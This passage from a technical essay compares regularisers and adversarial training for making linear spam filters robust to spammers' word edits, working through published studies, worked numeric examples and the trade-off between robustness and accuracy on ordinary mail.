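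The spammer could make up to 20 edits. In one version of the test, the spammer knew the filter exactly. In the other, the spammer knew only which words the filter used, trained a substitute filter on 500 messages, and sent the real filter the messages that got past the substitute.

Without an attack, ordinary and security-aware feature selection performed about equally well. Ordinary selection was occasionally better, but not by a statistically significant amount. Under attack, filters built with security-aware selection caught significantly more spam at every feature set size, whether the spammer knew the filter or used a substitute. The spammer also had to make more edits on average.

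A spammer who knows which words the filter uses, but has only a substitute filter to test against, can still evade the real one almost every time with up to 20 edits. If the filter's words are chosen more carefully, evasion takes more edits, but this doesn't stop a spammer who is willing to make 20.

Zhang and colleagues report a pattern among the selected features only for the PDF files, where their method mainly chose keywords that occur more often in malicious files than in legitimate ones. The attacker in that test could only add keywords, so keywords typical of legitimate files were risky to rely on. Similarly, a filter that expects spammers only to append text should prefer words that are common in spam and rare in ham. The TREC spammer could also delete or disguise words, which makes spam words less dependable.

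### Whether even weights predict security

Simulating attacks on every candidate set is slow, whereas evenness can be calculated directly from the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether evenness could replace the simulated attacks. They used a different formula from Demontis and colleagues. If F_k is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k heaviest words, then

E = (2 / (d − 1)) · (d − F₁ − F₂ − … − F_d)

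This formula gives 1 when all the weights have the same absolute size and 0 when only one is nonzero. It uses the whole distribution of weights, whereas the ratio used by Demontis and colleagues compares the average with the maximum. For the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), the formula gives 0.67 and the ratio gives 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear filters on 200 messages each and found almost no correlation between how even a filter's weights were and the average number of edits needed to evade it. This surprised them, given the earlier advice to keep weights even. They suggest the reason is that evenness depends only on the weights and not on the messages.

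The four-word filter shows how this can happen. With a weight of 1.5 on every word and a bias of −2.5, a message containing all four words scores 3.5, and the spammer has to delete three of them to evade the filter. With the same weights and a bias of −5, the message scores 1, and one deletion is enough. An uneven filter with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2.5 requires two deletions, so it is easier to evade than the first even filter and harder than the second.

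This result may be consistent with the experiment on five regularisers. Demontis and colleagues compared filters whose evenness ranged from 4% to 96%. If Zhang and colleagues trained all 200 filters with the same method, the filters' evenness probably varied much less, and chance differences in the small training sets could have hidden any effect of evenness. An l-infinity regulariser may therefore improve security even though evenness is a poor way to choose between filters trained the same way.

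Later work on Android malware found a clearer connection between even weights and security. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) evened out the weights of a linear malware detector and reports better security than earlier methods of doing so. Demontis describes the detector as a standard SVM with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. The limits can differ between features, depending on how easily an attacker can change each one. A spam filter could set tighter limits on the weights of ham words, which a spammer can add freely, than on those of spam words that the advertisement needs.

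*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) tested this detector and found that an attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to get a malicious app past it. The detector caught slightly less unaltered malware than the other detectors did. The study also measured evenness differently, by calculating how much each feature contributed to the decision on a particular app. On two datasets, detectors with more even contributions were significantly more robust.

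One of the measures multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. For a linear detector, the result is the feature's weight if the feature is present and zero if it is absent. The measure therefore depends on the app itself, which Zhang and colleagues thought weight evenness did not. But the attacker in this study could only add features, and the measure is zero for any feature the original app lacks. An even spread of contributions from the existing features therefore can't directly make it harder to add new ones. The two may be connected because a detector that spreads its weight over the features already present usually does the same with the features an attacker might add.

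## Do sparse weights help or hurt against sparse attacks?

The dual-norm argument implies that even weights are the better defence against a spammer who makes a few large changes, and Demontis and colleagues' results with an l-infinity SVM trained on spam supported this. In *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014) argue instead that the best defence against sparse attacks is an l1 regulariser, which gives sparse weights. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2018) repeat the claim in a longer journal article, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*.

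Both sides largely agree that the spammer changes few features, because the message still has to work as an advertisement. They disagree about whether the filter's weights should be sparse. Wang's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Robust and Adversarial Data Mining*, makes a detailed case for sparse weights, and most of the disagreement stems from what the spammer in its experiments knows and can do.

### A game in which all the spam moves together

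Wang hardens a linear filter by playing a game in rounds:

1. The operator fits the filter to the original mail with an l1 or l2 regulariser.
2. The spammer, who knows the weights, chooses one shift, α, and adds it to the feature vector of every spam message.
3. The operator refits the filter to the ham and the shifted spam.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the l1 sizes of all the shifts add up to a fixed budget.

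With the logistic loss, the spammer chooses the shift that minimises

average over spam of ln(1 + exp(g(x + α))) + λ‖α‖

The first term is the loss on the spam if it were labelled ham, so it falls as the spam becomes more like ham. The second term is the spammer's penalty, measured by the l1 or l2 norm. Two regularisers and two spammer penalties give four versions of the game. Unlike RAD, the game does not keep earlier versions of the spam in the training set.

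The budget is dλ*/√n, where d is the number of features, n is the number of training messages and λ* is the regulariser strength that works best when the operator trains on older mail and validates on newer mail. Wang derives this by assuming that the shift changes every feature equally. A shift of the same l2 length that changed only one feature would have an l1 size √d times smaller, or about seven times smaller with 50 features. The budget is therefore rather large for a spammer who makes sparse attacks.

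The shared shift explains little of the disagreement, even though simulated attacks on spam filters usually alter each message separately. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), for example, the spammer may change up to a set number of words in each message and picks the changes that lower that message's score most. But if features can take any value, the best change under a fixed budget depends only on the weights of a linear filter, so it is the same for every message. Sharing does matter when features record only whether a word is present, because a spammer cannot delete a word from a message that doesn't contain it.

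The sparse version of the game may even favour more equal weights. The smallest l1 shift that lowers a spam score by a given amount changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight. When the operator refits the filter, that feature separates spam from ham less well, so its weight tends to fall. In the earlier five-feature data, the spam and ham averages differ by 4 in the first feature and by 1 in each of the others. If the spammer lowers the first feature of all spam by 1 in each of three rounds, all five differences become 1, and the best refitted filter without a regulariser has five equal weights. An l1 regulariser counteracts this because it tends to drop weak features.

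### How the filters did on later mail

Wang tested the game on 128,117 emails from public mailing lists and a spam trap, arranged by date from April 1999 to May 2006. The operator trained on early mail, and the test measured F1 on mail from later years. These are the scores with the logistic loss:

| Filter's regulariser | Spammer's cost in the game | F1, Jan 2000 to Apr 2003 | F1, Apr 2003 to May 2006 |
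|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | No game | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| l2 | l2 | 0.962 | 0.939 |
| l2 | l1 | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| l1 | No game | 0.961 | 0.922 |
| l1 | l2 | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| l1 | l1 | 0.970 | 0.955 |

The filter with an l1 regulariser did best when it trained against the sparse attack, but in the later period the l2 filter trained against the same attack was only 0.002 behind, and Wang gives no margins of error. Without the game, the l1 filter was worse than the l2 filter in both periods. Switching the l2 filter's training from the dense attack to the sparse one made a larger difference, raising its score in the later period by 0.014, so the table is better evidence for training on sparse attacks than for using sparse weights.

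The game also raised the l1 filter's F1 on the later mail with other losses, from 0.922 to 0.937 with the squared loss and from 0.932 to 0.941 with the hinge loss. Wang compares these scores with the lower scores of earlier game-based methods but gives no l2 scores for either loss.

The benefit also depended on how long the game ran. With l1 on both sides, average F1 over six yearly test sets rose from 0.955 before the first shift to a peak of 0.960, when the spammer had slightly exceeded the budget. Over that span, F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.970 on the first year's mail but rose from 0.931 to 0.938 on the last year's.

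Another comparison used the first 400 emails for training and the last 4,000 for testing. At the same false positive rate, an l2 filter missed less spam when trained against the sparse attack than when trained against the dense one. But Wang plots only false positive rates of 40% and above, which are too high for any email service.

The spammers of 2003 to 2006 had never seen the finished filter, so these tests measure how well it handles gradual changes in spam rather than attacks aimed at it. The scores are useful to an operator who rarely retrains, but they don't show how many edits a spammer would need after finding the filter's heaviest weights, which is what Demontis and colleagues measured.

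Wang also used kernel principal component analysis to compress 266,378 features, mostly counts of words and symbols, into 50 components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, so a filter that uses only five components can still give a nonzero weight to nearly every word, and a spammer who wants to change a single component may have to change many words. Wang's results on sparse weights and sparse attacks are therefore weak evidence about filters that use few words or spammers who edit few words.

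One of the thesis's main arguments for the sparse attack comes from a game against an l2 filter, in which the l1 spammer changed 13 of the 50 features and reached a stable state at a lower cost than the l2 spammer. Each l1 shift should change only the feature with the largest weight, so the 13 presumably accumulated over many rounds. Wang takes the result as a sign that the l1 cost describes spammers more realistically, but the 13 features are components that could involve most of the vocabulary.

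The comparison also covers only l1 and l2, so even a clear win for l1 would not show that it beats l-infinity, the regulariser that the dual-norm argument supports. But this omission explains only part of the disagreement. An l2 regulariser penalises one heavy weight more than several light ones with the same total, so the dual-norm argument also implies that l2 should do better than l1 against sparse attacks. Demontis and colleagues' altered digit is consistent with this, since the sparse attack left the l1 SVM with a much lower score than the l2 SVM.

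### A spammer who picks features at random

In a separate test on Spambase, Wang attacked filters that had already been trained without the adversarial game, one with an l1 regulariser and one with an l2 regulariser. The attack changed a random 20% of the 57 features, or about 11. In every spam message, it reduced the value of each chosen feature by a fraction δ if the feature's weight was positive, and increased it by the same fraction if the weight was negative. The two filters started at nearly the same accuracy, but as δ rose from 0 to 40%, the l1 filter's F1 and AUC fell much more slowly.

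This spammer uses the sign of each weight but ignores its size. For a message with feature values xⱼ, the average fall in the score is

0.2 · δ · Σ|wⱼ|xⱼ

The sum is a weighted l1 norm of the weights, the kind of quantity an l1 regulariser keeps small, so the test suits the l1 filter. Suppose one filter has weights (3, 0, 0, 0), another has (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), and a message contains all four words. If the spammer deletes one word at random, the score falls by 0.75 on average with the first filter and by 1.5 with the second. If the spammer deletes the word with the largest weight, the score falls by 3 with the first and by 1.5 with the second. The sparse filter is safer against random deletion but easier for a spammer who knows the weights to evade.

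The attack also can't insert new ham words, because increasing a word's frequency by 40% has no effect if the word doesn't occur in the message. The test therefore excludes the method that Lowd and Meek found so effective.

Wang's theoretical argument also tacitly assumes that the spammer chooses features without knowing the filter's weights. If the weights and the shift are both mostly zeros, their nonzero entries will often not overlap, and the shift will have no effect. For example, if a filter uses five of 50 features and the spammer picks five at random, there is about a 58% chance that none match. But the spammer in the game knows the weights and has no reason to change a feature the filter ignores.

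### What the lasso theorem protects against

The other theoretical support for sparse weights is a theorem on linear regression by Xu and colleagues, which shows that the lasso is a form of robust regression. Let X be the training data, with one row for each example and one column for each feature. An attacker adds a shift δⱼ to each column j, and the length of that shift may be at most λⱼ. The largest error the attacker can cause is

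max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σ λⱼ|wⱼ|

where Δ is the table whose columns are the shifts. Changing column j moves the predictions by wⱼδⱼ, so it can lengthen the vector of errors by at most λⱼ|wⱼ|. The attacker reaches this limit for all the features at once by pushing every prediction further in the direction of its existing error. With the same limit for every column, the last term is an l1 regulariser.

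Wang's theorem shows that l1 regularisation makes a filter robust to an attack that isn't sparse, so it doesn't support Wang's conclusion that l1 is the right choice against sparse attacks. Each feature in the theorem has its own limit, so changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can change, and the worst attack changes every feature with a nonzero weight. Together, the limits work like an l-infinity limit across the features. The dual of l-infinity is l1, so the theorem agrees with the dual-norm argument.

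Suppose instead that the lengths of the column shifts may add up to at most λ. The attacker's best strategy is then to shift only the column of the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the penalty becomes λ‖w‖∞. With λ = 1 and weights of (3, 1, 1, 1), the penalty is 6 under separate limits and 3 under a shared limit. The same proof therefore supports using an l-infinity regulariser when the attack really is sparse.

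The mismatch is easy to overlook because Wang proves the result for a single feature before stating it in general. With one feature, the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of the weights all equal |w|, so the choice of norm makes no difference.

### Smaller vocabularies and substitute words

Real spammers can also exploit the words a filter leaves out. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) studied spammers who replace a word with another that serves the same purpose, such as "cash" for "money" or "claerance" for "clearance". Their model groups such words into equivalence classes and assigns swaps within a class a lower cost than the usual l1 cost does.

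Swapping a word for a synonym helps a spammer more when the filter has a small vocabulary. Suppose "money" and "cash" both have a spam weight of 2. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the score unchanged. If the operator keeps only "money" in the vocabulary, the same swap lowers the score by 2, and the email's reader hardly notices the difference. An l1 regulariser can have the same effect even if the operator removes no words, because it often keeps one of two closely related words and gives the other a weight of zero.

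Li and Vorobeychik tested how the number of features affects the error rates of naive Bayes, linear SVMs, nonlinear SVMs, and a neural network. They kept the features whose frequencies differed most between spam and ham.

| Data | Training / test messages per run | Features available | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 / 2,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-Spam email | 1,158 / 289 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
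| Internet advertisements | 476 / 119 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

The simulated spammer could query the filter a limited number of times and sent the original message if it found no way past the filter without changing the message too much. The error rates appear only in graphs. Without an attack, the error on the Enron mail was typically lowest with a moderate number of features. Under attack, the best number was higher, although using more features also increases the risk of fitting chance patterns. When much of the mail was spam, successful evasion could account for most of the errors. The damage grew with the size of the equivalence classes, which Li and Vorobeychik varied by treating words as equivalent if they differed by up to two, three or four letters.

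The pattern may be weaker on some datasets. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer asked why error rates on the Ling-Spam and advertisement data did not fall as they did elsewhere in the paper.

The simpler of the paper's two remedies merges each equivalence class into one feature. For presence features, the merged feature is 1 if any word in the class occurs in the message. For frequencies, it is the total frequency of the class. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. This filter often made significantly fewer errors on the Enron mail than two earlier game-based methods. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where the ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate. Merging reduces the number of features without leaving the spammer an unused substitute.

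The second remedy includes the attack in the training loss. Li and Vorobeychik treat filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which the operator commits to a filter and each spammer then responds to it. The operator minimises

α · (hinge loss on ham) + (1 − α) · (hinge loss on attacked spam) + λ‖w‖₁

where α sets the relative importance of the two kinds of error. The method writes the weights and the spammers' best responses as one large optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. To make it solvable, Li and Vorobeychik group the spam into 100 clusters with one spammer for each, and add new attacks to the problem only as the current filter provokes them.

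They tested the resulting filter against two spammers, one with five queries and a cost limit of 5, the other with ten queries and a cost limit of 20. It made far fewer errors than the alternatives on all three data sets. The number of nonzero weights in the filter rose as the spammer was allowed more queries. The regulariser was still l1, but including attacks in the loss made it worthwhile to use more words.

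### Which advice fits which spammer

Evenly spread weights are better when a spammer can probe a fixed filter, find its most useful words and change only a few of them. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the spammer is assumed to do. The results favoring l1 come from spammers who ignore the size of the weights, from changes in spam over time, or from a theorem that limits changes to each feature separately.

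Wang, Liu and Chawla's advice is reasonable for those other threats. An l1 regulariser limits the damage if the features contain errors unrelated to the filter's weights, or if a spammer can alter every feature by up to a fixed amount. It also becomes more suitable as the number of word edits grows, because the k-flip penalty approaches the l1 norm of the usable weights. If spammers keep changing the same few features, an operator can retrain the filter without those features, which works until the spammers notice and switch to another.

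An l1 regulariser can also be part of a good defence against informed spammers if the training loss already includes their attacks. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) identify l-infinity as the relevant regulariser when the attack's cost is an l1 distance. Yet their Stackelberg filter with an l1 regulariser made significantly fewer errors under attack than an SVM with an l-infinity regulariser. The Stackelberg filter had an advantage in this comparison because its training used the same model of the spammer as the test. Still, the result shows that the protection doesn't have to come from the regulariser. Including attacks in the loss can discourage the filter from relying on a few words, while the l1 regulariser removes words that add little.

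The Stackelberg method can handle only dozens of features, according to the same paper. An operator with a larger vocabulary can instead use an l1 regulariser inside the RAD loop, so that the generated attacks determine how many words the filter needs.

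## Measuring the hardened filter and its cost on ordinary mail

To judge a hardened filter, the operator attacks it afresh with spam it has never seen and checks how much unaltered ham it blocks.

### Testing the finished filter

A fair test has four steps:

1. Set each filter's threshold on unaltered ham kept out of training, so that every filter in the comparison blocks the same share of it, for example 1%.
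2. For each held-out spam message, find the smallest change that gets it past the finished filter at that threshold.
3. Plot the share of spam the filter still blocks at each budget. The value at a budget of zero is its detection rate on unaltered spam.
4. Do this once for l1 changes and once for l2 changes, and include the ordinary filter in both plots.

One search per message gives the whole curve, because a message that needs a change of size 3 gets through at every budget from 3 upwards and at none below. For a linear filter whose features can take any value, the smallest change has a formula,

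(g(x) − T) / ‖w‖∗

where T is the threshold. For word edits, the operator flips the words with the largest usable weights one at a time and counts how many it takes.

An attack on a neural filter may miss the smallest change that gets past it, which makes the filter look safer than it is. To reduce this risk, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest successful change. They compared their sets of attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four, on 13 image classifiers. With 4,000 passes through the classifier per image, their sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 classifiers under l2 but on only 8 under l1. Matching AutoAttack on all 13 under l1 took 12,000 passes, so an operator should allow more computation when testing a filter against sparse attacks.

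The same paper shows why a single budget isn't enough. One classifier can be stronger than another against small changes but weaker against large ones, so their curves cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. They also point out that existing benchmarks leave out sparse attacks, which matter most for word edits.

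Zhang and colleagues drew such curves for spam at a false positive rate of 1%. A filter with a higher rate is probably harder to evade, since its lower threshold forces the spammer to push the score down further, but they justify the fixed rate by saying that the opposite may be true. Each of their test sets held only about 1,250 ham messages, so a 1% rate meant 12 or 13 misclassified messages. An operator needs far more ham than that to hold the rate at 1%.

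### What three filters gain and lose

The five-feature data from the earlier example, with averages of μ = (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for spam and −μ for ham, show what such a test can reveal. With a bias of zero and an attacker who can alter both kinds of mail, the ratio used there to find the best weights also gives a filter's accuracy:

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / ‖w‖₂)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy.

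The ordinary filter has weights proportional to μ. Training against an l1 budget of 1.5 gives five equal weights, while training against an l-infinity budget of 0.5 leaves a nonzero weight only on the first feature. For the ordinary filter, w·μ is 5, and the l1 attack reduces it by 1.5 × 2 = 3. Dividing the remaining 2 by the length of the weight vector, 2.24, gives 0.89, and Φ(0.89) is 81.4%.

| Filter | Clean | l1 attack, 1.5 | l2 attack, 1.5 | l-infinity attack, 0.5 |
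|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 81.4% | 76.9% | 91.0% |
| Equal weights | 96.3% | 86.8% | 61.4% | 74.9% |
| First feature only | 97.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 93.3% |

Hardening the filter against the sparse attack raises its accuracy under that attack by 5.4 percentage points but lowers it by 2.4 points on clean mail and by 15.5 points under the dense attack. The hardened filter gives each weak feature the same weight as the strong one, which adds random variation to the score and reduces accuracy on clean mail.

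*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) splits the error under attack into the messages a filter gets wrong anyway and those it gets wrong only after the attack. Under the l1 attack, these shares are 1.3% and 17.3% for the ordinary filter, and 3.7% and 9.5% for the hardened filter, which has equal weights. The hardened filter makes more errors on clean mail, but the attack causes fewer additional errors.

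Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the l1 budget. Both filters score 91.0% at a budget of 1. The ordinary filter is better at smaller budgets, and the equal-weight filter leads by 81.4% to 67.3% at a budget of 2.

Training against the l2 attack does not lower clean accuracy on these data, because the weights keep the same proportions. With the correlated pair of features from the earlier example, however, training against an l2 budget of 0.375 raises accuracy under that attack from 68.9% to 73.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 86.8% to 84.1%.

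### Why attacking only spam raises false positives

Adversarial training for a spam filter alters only the spam, and this changes the threshold as well as the weights. With D short for ε‖w‖∗, the hinge losses given earlier are

- ham: max(0, 1 + g(x))
- spam: max(0, 1 − g(x) + D)

Now define a second score, h(x) = g(x) − D/2, which has the same weights and a lower bias. In terms of h, the losses become

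- ham: max(0, 1 + h(x) + D/2)
- spam: max(0, 1 − h(x) + D/2)

These are the losses for an attacker who alters both kinds of mail with half the budget. Training on attacked spam with budget ε therefore gives the same weights as training on attacked spam and ham with budget ε/2. The only difference is that the bias is higher by

½ε‖w‖∗

A higher bias raises every score, so the filter labels more mail as spam. The argument works for any loss that depends only on y·g(x), provided that training can set the bias freely and the attack lowers every spam score by the same amount. Word edits lower the scores by only roughly the same amount, because the words an attacker can change differ between messages.

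In the five-feature data, training on attacked spam with an l1 budget of 1.5 gives weights of (1.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and raises the bias by about 0.94. The resulting filter blocks 5.5% of the ham, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary filter. Nearly all the extra false positives come from the bias increase, since without it the filter would block 1.4% of the ham.

The threshold moves because the filter is trained as if every spammer attacks with the full budget. On 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, with all the spam altered in the worst way, the hardened filter stops 131 more spam messages than the ordinary one but also blocks 42 more ham messages. If none of the spam is altered, it still blocks 42 more ham messages but stops only 10 more spam messages. Even in the first case, the exchange is worthwhile only if blocking a ham message does less harm than missing about three spam messages.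 That is unlikely for most users, because deleting a spam message takes a few seconds, while the recipient of a blocked invoice or job offer may never find out about it.

The operator can avoid most of this added error on ordinary mail by keeping the hardened weights and resetting the threshold on unaltered ham, as in the first step of the test. In the five-feature data, the weights from spam-only training are the best for that attack at any false positive rate, so they remain the best after the threshold is reset.

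### Training against both budgets at once

The operator can also prepare for both kinds of spammer. Suppose the spammer may choose, for each message, either a sparse attack with budget ε₁ or a dense attack with budget ε₂. The most that a linear filter's score can fall is

max(ε₁‖w‖∞, ε₂‖w‖₂)

so the penalty inside the loss on each spam message is the larger of the two single penalties. Combining the attacks doesn't help the spammer. Spending half of each budget lowers the score by the average of the two falls, which can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for linear classifiers and any split of the budgets.

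Sometimes one budget makes the other redundant. For d features, the l1 size of a change is at least its l2 size and at most √d times that, as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes in its discussion of different norms. If the l1 budget ε₁ is no larger than the l2 budget ε₂, the l2 attacker can make every change the l1 attacker can. If ε₁ is at least √d times ε₂, the l1 attacker can make every change the l2 attacker can. With 200 features, training against both therefore differs from training against one only when the l1 budget is between 1 and about 14 times the l2 budget.

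In the five-feature data, an l1 budget of 1.5 and an l2 budget of 1 fall within this range. If the attacker can again alter both kinds of mail, the best filter makes the two penalties equal, with a first weight of 0.89 and 0.5 for each of the others:

| Filter | Clean | l1 attack, 1.5 | l2 attack, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 81.4% | 89.2% |
| Equal weights | 96.3% | 86.8% | 78.5% |
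| Trained against both | 98.1% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

The combined filter keeps most of the protection against the sparse attack and is more accurate on clean mail than the filter with equal weights. It is weaker than the ordinary filter against the dense attack.

For neural networks, which have no such formula, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training methods. The "max" method generates one attack of each type on every input and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The "avg" method trains on all of them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against l-infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against l1 attacks kept 66.2% under l1. When the attacker could choose the worse of the two attacks for each image, the network trained against both kept 61.1% with the "max" method and 59.4% with "avg". The network trained only against l-infinity fell to 16.4%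 in that test.

In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together appeared to resist all three, but accuracy fell to about half under attacks that don't use gradients. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a cutoff. Small changes to a dark pixel then had no effect on the output, so the gradient was no help in finding the larger changes that would have worked. A test of a neural filter should therefore include at least one attack that uses only the filter's decisions.

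Tramèr and Boneh also prove that no classifier can resist certain pairs of attacks together. Their data have one strong feature and many weak ones. A small l-infinity attack reverses all the weak features, while an l1 attack with a budget of 2 flips the strong one. Every classifier, linear or not, then has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks. The proof extends to other pairs of distinct dual norms. It doesn't cover l1 with l2, because l2 is its own dual, so an operator can still hope for a compromise like the one in the table.

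Later methods for several norms include Multi Steepest Descent, Extreme-norm Adversarial Training and RAMP, all of which *Generalist++* (2025) uses as baselines. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to a method by Jiang and Singh, and reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 under l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks combined. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. *S2O* counts an image only if the network resists all three attacks, so the score can't exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies. *Generalist++* defines "union robustness" as the average of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies, so a network that scores 90% and 50% would get 70%. These experiments use images, and the size of the compromise for word features remains untested.

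### When hardening has to cost accuracy

Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. Li and colleagues saw no significant loss when they tested RAD on handwritten digits. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that the effect depended partly on the amount of data. With few training images, l2 adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because it kept the network from fitting chance patterns. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and then became a loss.

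They also constructed data for which the loss is unavoidable. One feature has the right sign with probability p, say 95%. Another d features are each weakly related to the class, but together they identify it almost perfectly. With 100 weak features averaging 0.3 for spam and −0.3 for ham, a filter that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.6 moves each spam average from 0.3 to −0.3, so the weak features of spam look like those of ham.

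An attacked spam message whose strong feature still points to spam then looks exactly like an ordinary ham message whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A filter that gets such ham right must let the attacked spam through. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a filter that is right on 99% of clean mail can be right on at most 19% of attacked mail. A filter that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both.

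With a sparse attack, this conflict nearly disappears. An l1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but it takes only 2 off the sum of the weak ones, which averages 30 with a standard deviation of 10. A filter that adds up the weak features is still 99.7% accurate under this attack. The five-feature data behave differently because the strong feature provides most of the evidence there, and a sparse attacker targets it. The accuracy that hardening loses on ordinary mail therefore depends on whether the ordinary filter relies on features that the attack can change with a small budget.

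This also explains some conflicting advice about vocabulary size. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that adding weakly related pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered resistance to l-infinity attacks. Spammers who edit words are closer to the sparse attacker, and larger vocabularies worked better against them in the earlier experiments on Enron mail.

Vilucchio and colleagues analyse adversarial training of linear classifiers when training data are scarce compared with the number of features, which is common for text. They add a regulariser and calculate which norm gives the lowest error under attack. Against l-infinity attacks, an l1 regulariser beats l2 when data are scarce and the attack budget is large. With one training example per feature, the best choice shifts smoothly from the squared l2 norm to l1 as the budget grows, with a penalty between the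 two working best for medium budgets. These results support adding a dual-norm regulariser, but the theorems don't cover l1 attacks. It is a reasonable guess from the same mathematics that an l-infinity regulariser would help in the same way against a spammer who edits few words.

More data doesn't always eliminate the extra errors that adversarial training causes on ordinary inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified neural network that learns to classify from examples in its input. Except in one special case of the paper's data model, adversarial training leaves the network's error on unaltered inputs a fixed amount above the lowest possible value, even with unlimited examples.

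Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* for classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape. They compare the boundary that is best under attack with the one that is best on clean data. For a small attack budget ε under any norm, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth and to √ε if it has corners. If the boundary moves by an amount proportional to ε, only messages near it change class, and spam and ham are almost equally likely there. The loss of clean accuracy is then proportional to ε², so halving a small budget cuts the loss to about a quarter.

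This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which also applies to every classifier. In their data, the attack is large enough to reverse the weak features completely, and the strong feature takes only two values. Morris and colleagues assume small budgets and features that vary continuously, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to filters that record only whether a word is present. In their version for finite training sets, the number of examples required can also grow as fast as (1/ε)³ᵈ, where ε is the budget and d is the number of features. For five features and a budget of 0.1, that is 10¹⁵ examples.

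### Choosing the budget from a tolerated loss

The operator can first work out a budget that is certainly too large. Ribeiro and colleagues show for linear regression that adversarial training sets every weight to zero once the budget reaches

‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

where X holds the training inputs, y the outputs and the norm in the numerator is that of the attack. If the outputs are +1 for spam and −1 for ham, this is the size of the average of y·x over the training messages. For the five-feature data, it comes to 4 under l1 and 2.24 under l2, the budgets at which an attacker who can alter both kinds of mail makes them indistinguishable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* gives a similar limit for its own data, with a large error under attack once the l2 budget reaches the length of the class average. If the attacker can alter only spam, both limits double.

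Below the limit, the operator trains filters with several budgets, sets them all to the same false positive rate on validation mail and measures how much unaltered spam each one catches. The table does this for the five-feature data, with l1 training on spam only and a false positive rate of 1%:

| Training budget | Unaltered spam caught | l1 attack, 1.5 | l1 attack, 3 | l2 attack, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
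| 0 (ordinary) | 98.4% | 78.9% | 29.5% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 80.6% | 35.0% | 72.9% |
| 1.5 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 38.4% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 80.4% | 41.9% | 66.1% |
| 3 (equal weights) | 89.5% | 71.9% | 46.4% | 40.2% |

An operator who tolerates a loss of one percentage point on unaltered spam, about what Zhang and colleagues allowed, can use a budget of 1.5 but not 2. A small budget causes almost no loss, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 7.7 points. The filter with equal weights catches less spam than the ordinary one under an l1 attack of 1.5. It looked better in the earlier comparison because that attacker could also alter ham, which made the same budget twice as damaging.

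The operator should first discard the filters that lose too much clean detection, then choose the one that does best against the expected attack. This isn't always the remaining filter trained with the largest budget. If the operator accepted a loss of two points but expected spammers to have an l1 budget of only 1.5, a filter trained with a budget of 2 would catch slightly less attacked spam than one trained with 1.5. If spammers might have a budget of 3, the filter trained with 2 gains 12.4 points over the ordinary one under attack and loses 1.2 on unaltered spam. Equal weights would gain another 4.5 points under that attack but lose much more on unaltered spam and against dense attacks.

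The final figures should come from mail that the operator did not use to choose the budget, because the chosen filter may have done well on the validation messages by chance.

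## Neural filters and real message edits: where a norm describes the attack poorly

A linear filter gives each word a fixed weight, but a neural filter works on a sequence of tokens. A tokeniser produces these by splitting the message into whole words or fragments of words. The network then replaces each token with its embedding and computes the spam score from all the embeddings in order. The operator can set the attack budget on the embeddings or on the text. Embeddings are continuous, so the usual norms apply to them directly, but a spammer can change only the text.

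### An l2 budget on embeddings

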